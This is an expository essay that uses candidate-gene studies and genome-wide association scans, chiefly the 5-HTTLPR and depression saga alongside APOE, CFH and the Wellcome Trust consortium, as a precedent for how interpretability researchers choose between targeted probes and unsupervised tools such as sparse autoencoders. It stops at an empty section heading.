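# Candidate-gene and genome-wide studies as a precedent for interpretability research

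## Two ways to search a complex system, and the terms they need

A genome, a brain and an artificial neural network each have far more parts than anyone can study closely. Researchers who want to know which parts matter for some outcome can use a theory to pick a few and test those, or they can measure every part within reach and see what stands out. Testing a few parts takes less work, and the theory offers an explanation for a positive result, but researchers learn little if the theory led them to the wrong parts. Measuring everything does not require a theory to choose the parts, but it takes more work and tends to produce a long list of parts that nobody can explain.

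Human geneticists have tried both. In a candidate-gene study, researchers choose a gene on biological grounds and test whether differences in it are associated with a disease or another trait. Most of the links reported from these studies did not replicate. From the mid-2000s, geneticists turned to genome-wide association studies (GWAS), in which they test positions across the whole genome one by one. These gave reliable results, but the effects are tiny and hard to interpret. Neuroscientists face a similar choice. Some map a connectome, which is all the neurons in a nervous system (or part of one) and the synapses that join them. Others pick a circuit they have reason to care about and experiment on it.

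Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what a neural network does by examining its internals, face the same choice. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) divides the field's tasks by whether the concept is an input or an output. The concept is an input when a researcher wants to detect whether a text mentions dogs, and an output when a researcher wants to find out which concepts predict clicks on news headlines. An "unknown" concept in this sense can still be a familiar one, since a researcher can know what surprise is without knowing beforehand that it predicts clicks.

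### Variants, traits and the arithmetic of association

The human genome is a sequence of about three billion chemical letters of four kinds, and any two people's sequences match at almost every position. A variant is a position where people differ. Most association studies use single-letter variants, where some people have an A, for example, and others a G. A trait is any characteristic that varies from person to person, such as height or whether someone has had depression. A variant and a trait are associated if they occur together more often or less often than they would by chance.

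Suppose researchers recruit 1,000 people who have a certain disease and 1,000 who do not, and check who carries a particular variant. These counts are invented:

| | Have the disease | Do not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the variant | 300 | 250 |
| Do not carry it | 700 | 750 |

Among carriers, the odds of having the disease are 300 to 250, or 1.2. Among everyone else, they are 700 to 750, or about 0.93. Dividing 1.2 by 0.93 gives an odds ratio of about 1.29. A ratio of 1 would mean no association. For a rare disease, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the risks, so carriers would get the disease about 1.3 times as often as other people.

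Two groups of 1,000 would seldom contain exactly the same number of carriers, even if the variant had nothing to do with the disease. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real association. For the table above, a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.012. Many fields treat anything below 0.05 as statistically significant. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the finding is false.

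Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If 30% of all people with the disease carry the variant, compared with 25% of all people without the disease, a study with 1,000 people in each group has about a 70% chance of reaching p < 0.05. With 100 people in each group, the chance drops to about 12%.

Low power makes researchers miss real effects and, less obviously, makes their positive results less trustworthy. Suppose geneticists test 1,000 genes, of which only 10 affect the disease, each about as strongly as the variant in the table. With 100 people per group, they will detect roughly one of the 10, while 5% of the other 990 genes, or about 50, will pass the threshold by chance. With 1,000 people per group, they will detect about seven of the 10, but there will still be about 50 false results. Now suppose the geneticists' theory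 had been so good that 500 of the 1,000 genes they tested affected the disease. Even the small studies would then give about 60 true results and only 25 false ones. A targeted search with weak experiments can therefore work if researchers are good at choosing what to test.

Researchers who scan the genome give up that help from theory and compensate with a much stricter threshold. A million tests at p < 0.05 would produce about 50,000 false positives even if no variant had any effect. Geneticists therefore divide 0.05 by a million, roughly the number of independent tests in the genome, and require a p-value below 5 in 100 million, which they call genome-wide significance. Testing a million variants instead of one requires only about five times as many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting the variant in the table, researchers need about 1,250 people per group if they test it alone at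 p < 0.05, and about 6,300 per group at the genome-wide threshold.

A signal that passes the threshold identifies a stretch of DNA, which geneticists call a locus, rather than a single variant or gene. A locus may contain many variants and several genes. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so someone who carries one variant usually carries many nearby variants too, and they all show the association.

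The heritability of a trait is the share of its variation in a given population that is due to genetic differences. It describes that population under its own conditions and does not divide any one person's height or illness into a genetic part and an environmental part. A trait is polygenic if very many variants influence it, each with a small effect. Researchers predict such a trait with a polygenic score. For each variant, they count how many copies of a given letter a person has (0, 1 or 2) and multiply the count by the variant's estimated effect, then add up the results.

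### Activations, features and the tools for finding them

A language model takes in text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers called activations for each token, often several thousand of them. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Eric Ho, the founder of the interpretability company Goodfire, points out that neuroscientists struggle to get any signal out of a single neuron, whereas anyone with access to a model can read all of its neurons and weights. Recording everything in a model therefore takes almost no effort, and the difficulty is in deciding what its parts are.

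Each neuron supplies one number in the list, but a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features rather than individual neurons. A feature is a property of the input or the computation that they think the network represents, often as a direction in the space of activations. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* illustrates this with a network of three neurons. Researchers give it many texts about cats and average each neuron's activation, which gives a point such as (0.8, 0, 0.35). The arrow from the origin to that point may be the network's cat direction.

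Directions help because a space has room for more of them than it has dimensions, if they can overlap a little. Three arrows in a flat plane, each at 120 degrees to the others, can stand for three features although the plane has only two dimensions. But the features interfere with one another. When one is fully active, a reading along either of the other arrows gives minus one half instead of zero. A space of several thousand dimensions has room for a huge number of arrows that are almost at right angles to one another, and the interference stays small as long as few features are active at once. Researchers call this way of storing features superposition. Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, motivates the idea in The Cognitive Revolution's *Mechanistic Interpretability*, a podcast interview, by arguing that a language model can surely represent more than 4,096 things, even if its layers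 are only 4,096 numbers wide.

Researchers don't all use the word "feature" in the same way. Peng and colleagues use it for a single number in a layer's output or in a decomposition of that output, and use "concept" for the property that a person would put into words. In this report, "feature" means the property or its direction.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a chosen concept from a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. To build one, researchers collect texts with and without the concept and train the classifier to tell them apart using only the activations. The probe depends on the texts they thought to collect, and as Astral Codex Ten notes, a network might have separate directions for cats in biology, cats as pets and cats as a metaphor. Even a successful probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information. Researchers can test that with activation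 patching, in which they replace an activation with one from another input and observe the network's behaviour. If a network completes a sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris", and patching in an activation from a sentence about the Colosseum changes the answer to "Rome", that activation carries the information that decides the answer.

With a probe the researcher has to name a concept in advance, and with patching a behaviour. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) requires neither. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the network they want to understand. It converts an activation vector x into a list z, usually much longer than x but almost entirely zeros, and then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of directions from a dictionary that it has learned, with the numbers in z as the weights. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent. In one common version, training minimises

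$$\mathcal{L} = ||\hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x}||_2^2 + \lambda ||\mathbf{z}||_1$$

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation. The squared term penalises errors in the rebuilding, and the term with λ penalises the use of many latents at once. The hope is that any one text involves few of the concepts the network knows, so that a dictionary which rebuilds each activation from a few entries will have roughly one entry per concept.

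*Methodological disaster zone* calls these dictionary directions candidate features. "Candidate" here means nearly the opposite of what it means in genetics, because nobody chose these directions beforehand and someone still has to work out what each one means. There are too many latents to inspect by hand, so researchers usually show another language model texts on which a latent is strongly active and texts on which it is not, and ask what the active ones share. Peng and colleagues defend SAEs for this kind of discovery, but grant that simpler methods have done better in large evaluations where the concept was known from the start.

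### Existing comparisons between genes and features

Interpretability researchers often borrow terms from biology, including genetics. Chris Olah, a founder of mechanistic interpretability (which tries to reverse-engineer networks into understandable parts), lists such comparisons in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (Olah, 2021). One compares a model to an organism and its features to genes. Evolutionary biologists have found it useful to think of selection as acting on genes rather than whole organisms, and Olah suggests that training might similarly act on features. He thinks, with low confidence, that many neurons may start out detecting similar things, until one does this best and the rest shift to other tasks, much as one version of a gene displaces the others.

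Elsewhere in the same note, Olah compares neurons to genes. Biologists use the term pleiotropy for a gene that has several unrelated effects, and Olah likens this to polysemanticity, his term for a neuron that does several unrelated things. The two comparisons do not combine into one mapping, because features and neurons are different objects, and researchers talk about features because neurons made poor units. Olah does not claim that the comparisons combine, and he calls the piece a rough note that he might not stand by after more thought. His genetic comparisons concern how networks form and what their parts are like, not how a researcher should search for the parts that matter.

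In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* (2024), Daniel Tan comes closer to a question of research strategy by likening the use of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety to trying to cure diseases by understanding every gene in the human genome. He grants that this is very powerful when it works and that the effort can prove worthwhile over many later applications, but he points out that some diseases still resist treatment despite all that is known about the genome. He prefers an approach more like trying out treatments to see what helps, and mentions that people practised inoculation long before Robert Koch developed his germ theory of disease.

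Tan contrasts understanding a mechanism with testing what works from the outside. Candidate-gene studies and genome-wide scans would both fall on the same side of this contrast, because both try to connect genes with traits. His essay gives a reason to doubt whether looking inside models is the best use of a safety researcher's time, but it does not help someone who has already decided to look inside choose where to begin.

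Geneticists often call genome-wide scans "hypothesis-free", but McGrath used the term differently when he said on The Cognitive Revolution that interpretability researchers learn a lot by tinkering with models in a relatively hypothesis-free way. His host, Nathan Labenz, took this to refer to unsupervised methods such as SAEs. McGrath replied that he mainly meant a person who sits down with a model and asks what structure is there, like a naturalist or someone observing the stars. This is exploration by hand, whereas a genome-wide scan uses a fixed test and a fixed threshold. McGrath likes unsupervised methods for much the same reason he likes exploring by hand, but he added that an SAE comes with "a fairly strong hypothesis", namely that features are directions.

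Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, gave an example in the same conversation of what this hypothesis can hide. Language models can represent the days of the week as points on a ring, which suits arithmetic that starts over after seven. An SAE trained on those activations would return a separate entry for each day but none for the ring. Genome-wide scans have a comparable built-in assumption, so they too find only what their test can detect. Researchers normally test each variant by itself, and *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks Through Variable Importance* (2019) points out that this can have low power when the genetics of a trait are complex.

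Labenz also asked whether features are as real as genes. McGrath suspected that biologists could name plenty of awkward cases for the gene too, though he considers it a good way to divide up the world. He described two problems with SAE features. The dictionary reconstructs the model's activations imperfectly, so it misses part of the computation. The label for a latent may also be wrong, even if the latent is a genuine unit. A geneticist who finds a signal at some position in the genome may not know what it does, but can be certain that the position exists.

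Balsam sees unsupervised methods as a source of hypotheses that help researchers decide where in a model to look and which experiments to run. On that view, researchers would catalogue first and run targeted tests afterwards, so the two ways of searching would be stages of one project rather than competing approaches.

When Roelof Botha of the investment firm Sequoia Capital interviewed Ho, he brought up the Human Genome Project, the international effort that finished reading the human DNA sequence in 2003. Ho had been describing his hope of shaping neural networks deliberately, and Botha compared this to genetics, where people first read DNA, then tried to understand it, and now edit it. Ho agreed that his company thinks about the analogy a lot, then turned to its work with the Arc Institute on a model trained on DNA. The analogy is about reading a system in order to edit it. A reference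 sequence gave geneticists the positions to test, but it did not show which variants influence a trait. To find those, they still had to choose between testing candidate genes and scanning the genome.

In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, Deng and Jin borrow methods as well as vocabulary from biology. They use transcoders, close relatives of SAEs, to extract 16,384 features from each MLP layer (a layer that processes every token separately) of two small Gemma 3 models. They link features that are active together across a million tokens of text and analyse the resulting networks with tools that neuroscientists developed for brains. They ask whether language models and brains are organised similarly, which is again a different question from how best to search them.

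All of these gene comparisons are informal, and none compares the search for an expected mechanism in a model to a candidate-gene study. That comparison has to be built from the cases and tested against them. The arithmetic of the invented table suggests checking, in each case, how often theory pointed researchers to a part that mattered and whether their experiments could have detected effects of the size that turned out to exist.

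## The serotonin transporter gene and depression

Researchers have studied the serotonin transporter gene more often than any other candidate gene for depression. Nerve cells use serotonin to signal to one another, and the transporter protein then carries it back into the cell. Prozac and many other antidepressants block this protein. Depression also runs in families, and *The Genetics of Major Depression* (Flint and Kendler, 2014) gives its heritability as 37%, based on twin studies. If genes affect depression, and drugs that act on the transporter can relieve it, the transporter's gene is a reasonable place to look.

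Most researchers who studied the serotonin transporter gene tested a variant called 5-HTTLPR, a stretch of repeated DNA that comes in a short and a long form. It lies in the gene's promoter, the region that controls how much of the protein a cell makes. According to the review *Depression research*, the short form appears to make the gene less active, so that cells produce less transporter and take up less serotonin. The variant was also a practical choice because it was large and therefore relatively easy to measure with the methods of the time, as Border and colleagues (2019) point out in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*.

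In 1996, Klaus-Peter Lesch and colleagues reported that the short form reduced the gene's activity in laboratory cells. They also found that people with at least one short copy scored higher on neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood that makes depression more likely. But attempts to link the variant to depression itself gave inconsistent results. Avshalom Caspi, Terrie Moffitt and their colleagues thought this might be because the variant matters only in some environments.

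They tested this idea in 847 New Zealanders and published the result in 2003. The participants, aged 26, were interviewed about stressful events of the past five years, such as losing a job. These events were more strongly associated with depression in people with short copies of the variant, although the variant alone did not affect the risk. Geneticists call this a gene-by-environment interaction. Other evidence seemed to fit. In brain scans, the amygdala, a region involved in fear, reacted more strongly to threatening pictures in people with the short form. Monkeys with a similar variant coped worse with early separation from their mothers. By July 2018 the 2003 paper had more than 8,000 citations.

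### Conflicting meta-analyses

Many groups tried to replicate the interaction, and others pooled their results in meta-analyses. Marcus Munafò's group pooled five studies and Neil Risch's group, in 2009, pooled 14. Neither found an interaction, according to *Individual biological sensitivity to environmental influences*. In 2011, Katja Karg and colleagues found one after pooling 54 studies with 40,749 participants. *The serotonin theory of depression*, a review of earlier reviews, lists two more positive results. Sharpley and colleagues pooled 81 studies in 2014 and obtained a p-value of about one in a million. Bleys and colleagues pooled 51 studies in 2018 and obtained an odds ratio of 1.18, where 1 would mean that stress has the same effect whichever form of the variant a person carries.

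Even with a p-value of one in a million, a meta-analysis of published results is only as reliable as the selection of those results. If researchers publish their positive findings and not the others, pooling more papers makes the p-value smaller whether or not the effect exists. Sharpley and colleagues also combined p-values rather than effect sizes, so their result doesn't indicate how large the interaction might be.

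To avoid these problems, Culverhouse, Bowes and colleagues (2013) published their plan, *Protocol for a collaborative meta-analysis of 5-HTTLPR, stress, and depression*, before they had results, and they analysed the original data from each participating study instead of published summaries. *Collaborative meta-analysis finds no evidence of a strong interaction* (Culverhouse, Saccone and colleagues, 2017) reported the results, which covered 38,802 people. In a main analysis of 21,135 of them, the odds ratio for the interaction was 1.05, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.91 to 1.21. Changing the definitions of stress and depression did not produce a significant result either. Stress itself was a strong risk factor across the studies. Culverhouse and colleagues concluded that any interaction must be modest in size and appear only in limited situations.

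### The candidates in very large samples

The serotonin transporter gene was one of almost 200 genes that researchers had tested for a link with depression by 2013. Flint and Kendler collected meta-analyses for 26 of them and found significant results for variants in seven. The significant meta-analyses had an average odds ratio of 1.35. The largest genome-wide scan of depression at the time had about a 90% chance of detecting a variant with an odds ratio of 1.2, but it detected none of these variants. Flint and Kendler therefore judged that the seven associations were probably false positives.

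Border and colleagues ran the most thorough test. They searched the medical literature from 1991 to 2016 and found 18 genes that had featured in at least 10 papers on depression. They registered their main analyses in advance and ran them on samples of between 62,138 and 443,264 people, whose data had not been part of the candidate-gene literature. Most of the detailed measures came from UK Biobank, a large British health study. UK Biobank had not measured repeat variants such as 5-HTTLPR, so they inferred these from nearby single-letter variants, which gave the right form at least about 92% of the time.

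For 16 of the genes, earlier researchers had concentrated on one variant. Border and colleagues tested each of these variants against eight measures of depression, including lifetime diagnosis, current severity and number of episodes. They also ran 32 tests per variant for interactions with stressors, including childhood abuse, adult trauma and poverty. To avoid missing any effects, they used a lenient p-value threshold of about 0.003, which corrects for the 16 variants but not for the 40 or so tests on each.

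The only result that passed was for a variant in the COMT gene. Each copy lowered current severity scores by a factor of 0.983, an effect so small that a study would need more than 100,000 people to detect it reliably. Chance alone would produce about two such results in 640 independent tests, though these tests overlap, so the comparison is rough. For 5-HTTLPR, the lowest p-value for a direct effect was 0.138. The lowest of its 32 interaction p-values was 0.041, and chance alone would put one or two of the 32 below 0.05.

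Border and colleagues also tested common variants across all 18 genes, in case earlier researchers had picked the right genes but the wrong variants within them. One gene, DRD2, which codes for a dopamine receptor, was clearly associated with depression in the largest sample, but not in UK Biobank. As a set, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than the rest of the genome. Some of them may still have tiny effects, since Flint and Kendler mention estimates that thousands of variants contribute to depression. But two decades of theory about the biology of depression had apparently not helped researchers choose genes better than they would have at random.

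### How the false findings arose

Genetic associations with diseases other than depression also often failed to replicate. In 2002, Joel Hirschhorn and colleagues reviewed reported associations between common variants and diseases of all kinds. Of 166 associations that researchers had studied at least three times, only six had replicated consistently.

Low power and poor guesses account for much of this, as in the earlier example of 1,000 genes. The same arithmetic gives a general formula. If R is the prior odds, meaning the number of true hypotheses that researchers test for every false one, and α is the significance threshold, then

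$$\text{share of positive findings that are true} = \frac{\text{power} \times R}{\text{power} \times R + \alpha}$$

Suppose that one hypothesis is true for every 1,000 that are false, power is 20%, and α is 0.05. The share of positive findings that are true is then 0.0002 / 0.0502, or about 0.4%.

Supporters of the serotonin theory would give 5-HTTLPR much better odds than one in 1,000. Even at odds of one in 10, only about 29% of positive findings would be true. A few replications might not settle the matter either, because each significant result multiplies the odds by power/α, which is only 4 when power is 20% and α is 0.05. If the odds started at one in 1,000, the hypothesis would need five significant results in a row, from independent studies, to become about as likely as not.

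In *A Critical Review of the First 10 Years of Candidate Gene-by-Environment Interaction*, Duncan and Keller (2011) started from an estimate by Helen Colhoun and colleagues that 95% of reported candidate-gene associations were false, and worked backwards to conclude that between 0.3% and 3% of the tested hypotheses were true. An interaction hypothesis might be even less likely to be true, because the researcher has to guess both the right variant and the right environment. The median study in their review had 345 participants. A study of that size has less than a 10% chance of detecting an interaction that explains 0.1% of the variation in the outcome, a moderate effect by the standards of genome-wide scans. With 10% power and 1% of hypotheses true, 98% of positive findings would be false.

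The formula also assumes that researchers publish every result. Duncan and Keller found strong signs that they did not. They collected all 103 psychiatric studies of interactions between candidate genes and environments published from 2000 to 2009. Of the studies that tested a new interaction, 96% (45 of 47) were positive, compared with 27% (10 of 37) of replication attempts. Journals have an obvious reason to reject a null result about an interaction nobody has heard of, but a failed replication of a famous finding interests readers.

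Publication bias seems to have affected the replications too. Larger studies should be more likely to detect a real effect, but the positive replications had a median of 154 participants and the negative ones had a median of 377. For negative replications published without a new positive finding in the same paper, the median was 1,019. Small studies seem to have had little chance of publication unless they had something positive to report.

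A researcher can also produce a false positive without hiding any studies. According to *I Just Ran a Thousand Analyses*, researchers in this area can often define the gene, the environment and the outcome in several ways. With 20 independent analyses of pure noise, the chance that at least one reaches p < 0.05 is 64%. Researchers can also look at subgroups. Some teams reported the 5-HTTLPR interaction only in women, and others only for sexual abuse or only in people with two short copies. Duncan and Keller excluded nine replication attempts for using a different genetic model from the original (for example, counting one short copy as equivalent to two) and eight for not reporting results for the same sex. A less strict reader could count many of these as confirmations. About 70% of the 315 papers that *Vulnerability or Sensitivity to the Environment* covers used samples that also appeared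 in other reports, so researchers had many chances to find something in the same data.

Even when an effect is real, the first estimate of it tends to be too large. The variant in the invented table has a true odds ratio of 1.29, which corresponds to a difference of five percentage points in the share of carriers. In a study with 100 people per group, the observed difference has to be about 13 points to reach p < 0.05, so a positive study will report an odds ratio of roughly 1.8 or more. Someone who plans a replication from that estimate will conclude that 200 people per group are enough for 80% power. The actual power will be about 20%, so the replication will probably fail even though the effect exists.

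Differences in ancestry can cause an error that is harder to remove. Suppose that 20% of people in one population and 40% in another carry a variant that has no effect on a disease, and that the disease is more common in the second population for an unrelated reason, such as diet. If 70% of the patients in a study and 50% of the comparison group come from the second population, then 34% of the patients will carry the variant, compared with 30% of the comparison group. Recruiting more people makes this false association more statistically significant. Researchers can correct for it by measuring ancestry from the rest of the genome, as Border and colleagues did, but not if they have measured only one gene.

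In *Gene-by-environment interaction studies have not properly controlled for potential confounders* (2013), Matthew Keller, Duncan's co-author, argued that most interaction studies had also failed to deal with confounding properly. If sex, for example, changes how stress affects people, the analysis has to adjust for sex and also include terms that let the effects of the gene and of stress vary with sex. When Border and colleagues left these terms out, as many earlier researchers had, the evidence for interactions looked stronger on average, though no additional result became significant.

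### Measuring stress well enough

Defenders of the original finding blamed the failed replications on poor measurement. Moffitt and Caspi (2014), in *Bias in a protocol for a meta-analysis of 5-HTTLPR, stress, and depression*, made this case against Culverhouse and colleagues' planned meta-analysis before the results were in. The hypothesis is that people with the short form become depressed because of stress. Depression also causes stressful events, such as divorce, so a study has to establish which came first. In the 2003 data, the interaction disappeared when the analysis used stressful events that happened after the depression. One of the two main analyses in the plan used lifetime measures, which cannot show whether the stress or the depression came first. People's memories of past depression are also unreliable, and Moffitt and Caspi cite evidence that lifetime reports miss at least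 half of all cases.

They also objected that the plan excluded samples of fewer than 300 people. Face-to-face interviews are expensive, so the studies that measured stress best were often small, while many of the largest used postal or telephone questionnaires. They argued that testing a specific hypothesis, unlike searching for new genes, does not necessarily require large samples.

They are right that a good hypothesis reduces the number of people a study needs, by a factor of about five in the earlier example. But a study of a few hundred people is still too small if the effects are as small as genome-wide scans of depression suggest. Border and colleagues calculate that a study would need about 34,100 people to detect even the strongest signal in the latest scan at p < 0.05 with 80% power. The small studies would be informative only if 5-HTTLPR had a far larger effect than that signal.

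If the interaction between 5-HTTLPR and stress were large enough for small studies to detect, poor measurement should not have hidden it from Border and colleagues. They simulated an extreme case in which half of the diagnoses and half of the reports of trauma were assigned at random. With a sample like theirs from UK Biobank, they would still have had almost a 100% chance of detecting an effect that a study of 1,000 people would have a 50% chance of detecting. Their measures were also good enough to show the effect of stress itself. Childhood trauma raised the odds of a lifetime diagnosis of depression by a factor of 1.66, while its interaction with 5-HTTLPR had an odds ratio of 0.99.

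Besides random error, Moffitt and Caspi worried about a systematic error, getting the order of stress and depression wrong. That objection has less force for childhood abuse, which usually comes before adult depression. Duncan and Keller considered whether small studies succeeded more often because they measured stress better, but argued that this would not explain why negative replications so often appeared alongside a new positive finding.

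Some researchers have since defended narrower or broader versions of the claim. *Time moderates the interplay between 5-HTTLPR and stress on depression risk* pooled 22 studies and found an interaction with chronic stress (odds ratio 1.43) but none with acute stress (1.01). This could be one of the limited situations that Culverhouse and colleagues left open, or it could be another of the many favourable subgroups in this literature. *Genome-wide stress sensitivity moderates the stress-depression relationship in a nationally representative sample* replaced the single variant with a score from the whole genome. It found that people with higher scores were more sensitive to stress, and presented this as a vindication of the 2003 paper. The result supports the general idea that genes affect how people respond to stress, which Duncan and Keller also accept on the evidence of twin studies, but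 it gives no reason to think that 5-HTTLPR is one of the variants responsible.

Candidate-gene studies of depression have continued. *A Systematic Review of Candidate Genes for Major Depression* (Norkeviciene, Gocentiene and colleagues, 2022) covers 141 studies from July 2012 to March 2019. Those studies reported significant results for 172 variants, but only 13 of these were confirmed in at least two studies. In 69% of the studies, the researchers did not report calculating statistical power.

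### Candidate genes that held up

One of the six associations that replicated in Hirschhorn's review was between Alzheimer's disease and APOE, a gene for a protein that carries cholesterol and other fats. Researchers at Duke University proposed the association in the early 1990s. They knew that the protein binds to amyloid, which forms plaques in the brains of people with the disease. They had also already linked the disease to a region of chromosome 19 that contains APOE, by tracing which stretches of DNA were shared by relatives with the disease. So their choice of gene relied partly on a search across the chromosomes that did not require any theory about the disease.

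The effect was also very large. In people of European ancestry, one copy of the risk form, ε4, roughly triples the odds of Alzheimer's disease, and two copies raise them more than tenfold. If 25% of healthy people carry ε4 and carriers have three times the odds, half of all patients will be carriers. About 60 people per group are enough to detect this difference at p < 0.05 with 80% power, and about 300 per group are enough at the genome-wide threshold. The small studies of the 1990s could therefore detect an effect of this size.

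Genes for alcohol metabolism are another success. The body breaks down alcohol in two steps. One enzyme turns it into acetaldehyde, which is toxic, and a second turns that into something harmless. Many people in East Asia carry a variant of the gene ALDH2 that leaves the second enzyme nearly inactive. When they drink, acetaldehyde builds up and they become flushed and nauseous, so they tend to drink less and are much less likely to become dependent on alcohol. A variant of ADH1B, which speeds up the first step, also protects against dependence. Genome-wide scans later found associations with both genes.

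Border named Alzheimer's disease and breast cancer as exceptions to his scepticism about single genes, according to Medical Xpress' *Study debunks 'depression genes' hypotheses* (2019). But breast cancer is not really a success for candidate genes, because geneticists located BRCA1, the first major risk gene, by tracing DNA through affected families, without first guessing which gene it would be.

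5-HTTLPR had a known effect on a protein, as the successful candidates did, but the link from the protein to the outcome was much less direct. Researchers can give a person with the ALDH2 variant a drink, measure the acetaldehyde in their blood and watch their face turn red, and it is easy to see why such a person would avoid alcohol. Many more steps separate a cell that takes up slightly less serotonin from a person who becomes depressed after a divorce. Nobody had measured most of those steps in the same people, and thousands of other genetic differences can also affect the outcome.

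## The first genome-wide scans and why they replicated

Besides testing candidate genes, geneticists in the 1990s traced stretches of DNA through affected families, as they had done to find BRCA1. This method, linkage analysis, doesn't require a theory about the disease, and it worked well when a single gene had a large effect. For schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and diabetes, it led to many reports that other groups could not replicate. In *The Future of Genetic Studies of Complex Human Diseases* (1996), Risch and Merikangas argued that linkage studies would need an unrealistic number of families to detect weak effects, but that association tests could detect them even if researchers had to test every gene in the genome.

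### Why association tests detect weaker effects

In the kind of linkage analysis that Risch and Merikangas considered, researchers recruit pairs of siblings who both have the disease. At any position in the genome, two siblings inherit the same copy from a given parent half the time. If affected siblings share a copy more often than that, a disease gene probably lies nearby. But a weak variant is seldom the reason both siblings became ill, so it barely changes how often they share a copy.

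The association test in their calculation compares affected people with their parents. A parent with one risk copy and one ordinary copy passes on each of them half of the time. If affected children receive the risk copy more often than that, the variant is associated with the disease. Suppose that each risk copy multiplies a person's risk by γ, and that a fraction p of all copies in the population are risk copies. Then

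$$\text{sharing between siblings} = \frac{1+w}{2+w}, \quad w = \frac{p(1-p)(\gamma-1)^2}{(p\gamma+1-p)^2}$$

$$\text{transmission of the risk copy} = \frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}$$

With γ = 1.5 and p = 0.5, sharing rises from 50% to only 51%, while transmission rises from 50% to 60%. As γ gets closer to 1, the linkage signal shrinks with the square of γ − 1, but the association signal shrinks only in proportion to γ − 1. Risch and Merikangas calculated how many families each method needs for 80% power:

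| Each risk copy multiplies risk by | Risk copies in the population | Families for linkage | Families for association |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 297 | 103 |
| 2 | 50% | 2,498 | 340 |
| 1.5 | 50% | 17,997 | 949 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 67,816 | 2,218 |

The association figures already allow for a million tests, with a threshold 2,000 times stricter than the one for linkage.

An association test works only if researchers measure the disease variant itself or a close neighbour that people inherit along with it. An association scan therefore needs hundreds of thousands of markers, whereas a linkage scan needs only about 500 because siblings share long stretches of DNA. For this reason, Risch and Merikangas thought the main obstacle was technological rather than statistical. According to *Child Development and Molecular Genetics*, nobody yet sold chips that could measure so many variants at once,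 and the few teams that attempted a scan measured only a few thousand.

Risch and Merikangas did not present their plan as a rejection of candidate genes. They described it as candidate-gene testing extended to every gene.

### Macular degeneration

The chips had arrived by 2005. That year, *Complement Factor H Polymorphism in Age-Related Macular Degeneration* (Klein et al., 2005) reported a genome-wide scan for a major cause of blindness in older people. Klein and colleagues knew of only one earlier whole-genome association study, on heart attacks. They compared 96 patients with 50 people without the disease. To make the contrast as sharp as possible, they chose patients who had both sight-threatening disease and large drusen (deposits behind the retina). The comparison group was older than the patients but had few or no drusen.

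Klein and colleagues analysed 103,611 variants and set their significance threshold at 0.05 divided by that number, or about 5 in 10 million. Two variants passed. One had no reading for 21 of the 146 people, and it no longer passed once the researchers filled these gaps by sequencing. The other was in CFH, the gene for complement factor H, a protein that restrains the complement system, which is a part of the immune system that attacks infections and diseased cells. People with two copies of the risk variant had 7.4 times the odds of the disease, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 19. Klein and colleagues then sequenced the gene and found a nearby variant that changes one of the protein's amino acids.

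*Complement System and Age-Related Macular Degeneration* cites a meta-analysis of 27,418 patients and 32,843 controls that confirmed the association. The paper also gives later estimates of the increase in risk, about 2.5 times for one copy and 6 times for two. Klein and colleagues had estimated 4.6 and 7.4, which were probably somewhat too large. According to *A new perspective on AMD pathogenesis*, a scan with 57,290 patients has since brought the number of associated loci to 60.

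The CFH finding was partly expected, because researchers had already found complement proteins in drusen and six linkage studies had pointed to the part of chromosome 1 that contains the gene. Two other teams found the same variant in 2005 without scanning the whole genome. *Complement factor H polymorphism and age-related macular degeneration* (2005) tested variants across the linkage region. *A common haplotype in the complement regulatory gene factor H (HF1/CFH)* (2005) started from the theory that complement causes drusen, and tested the gene for factor H because it lay in that region, using about 900 patients and 400 controls.

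That last study was a successful candidate-gene study. Its theory came from the diseased tissue, linkage had narrowed the location, and the effect was large. Theory alone had achieved less. *The Impact of the Human Genome Project on Complex Disease* points out that researchers had long known that inflammation contributes to macular degeneration, but this had not led them to a confirmed locus.

### Seven diseases at once

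One unusually strong variant did not show that scans would work for other diseases. In 2007, the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, a collaboration of more than 50 British research groups, published a much larger test. It compared about 2,000 patients with each of seven diseases to the same 3,000 controls, which avoided recruiting another 18,000 people for separate control groups of that size. The consortium's chip measured about 500,000 variants.

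With a threshold of 5 in 10 million, the consortium found 24 signals. Nine were for Crohn's disease (an inflammation of the bowel), seven for type 1 diabetes, three each for rheumatoid arthritis and type 2 diabetes, and one each for coronary artery disease and bipolar disorder. It found none for hypertension. About half the signals matched earlier findings, and by publication, follow-up studies had confirmed all but one of the others they had tested. *Optimizing the Power of Genome-Wide Association Studies* reports that most of the new associations have since replicated in independent samples.

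The consortium also checked whether its scan could detect 15 variants that earlier studies had established. It detected 13, and the other two had technical problems with their measurement. But some of the 13 gave only weak signals. Variants in PPARG and KCNJ11, two genes for proteins that diabetes drugs act on, had p-values of 0.0013 for type 2 diabetes. About 500 of the roughly 400,000 variants common enough to test well would have p-values that low by chance, so nobody would have picked out these two without the earlier studies.

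Other candidates did worse. The consortium found no strong association at the genes researchers had favoured for coronary artery disease. It also found no support for the variants they had linked to hypertension, though its chip covered some of those variants poorly. The strongest signal for coronary artery disease was in a part of chromosome 9 that no earlier study of the disease had highlighted.

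### Why almost every hit is true

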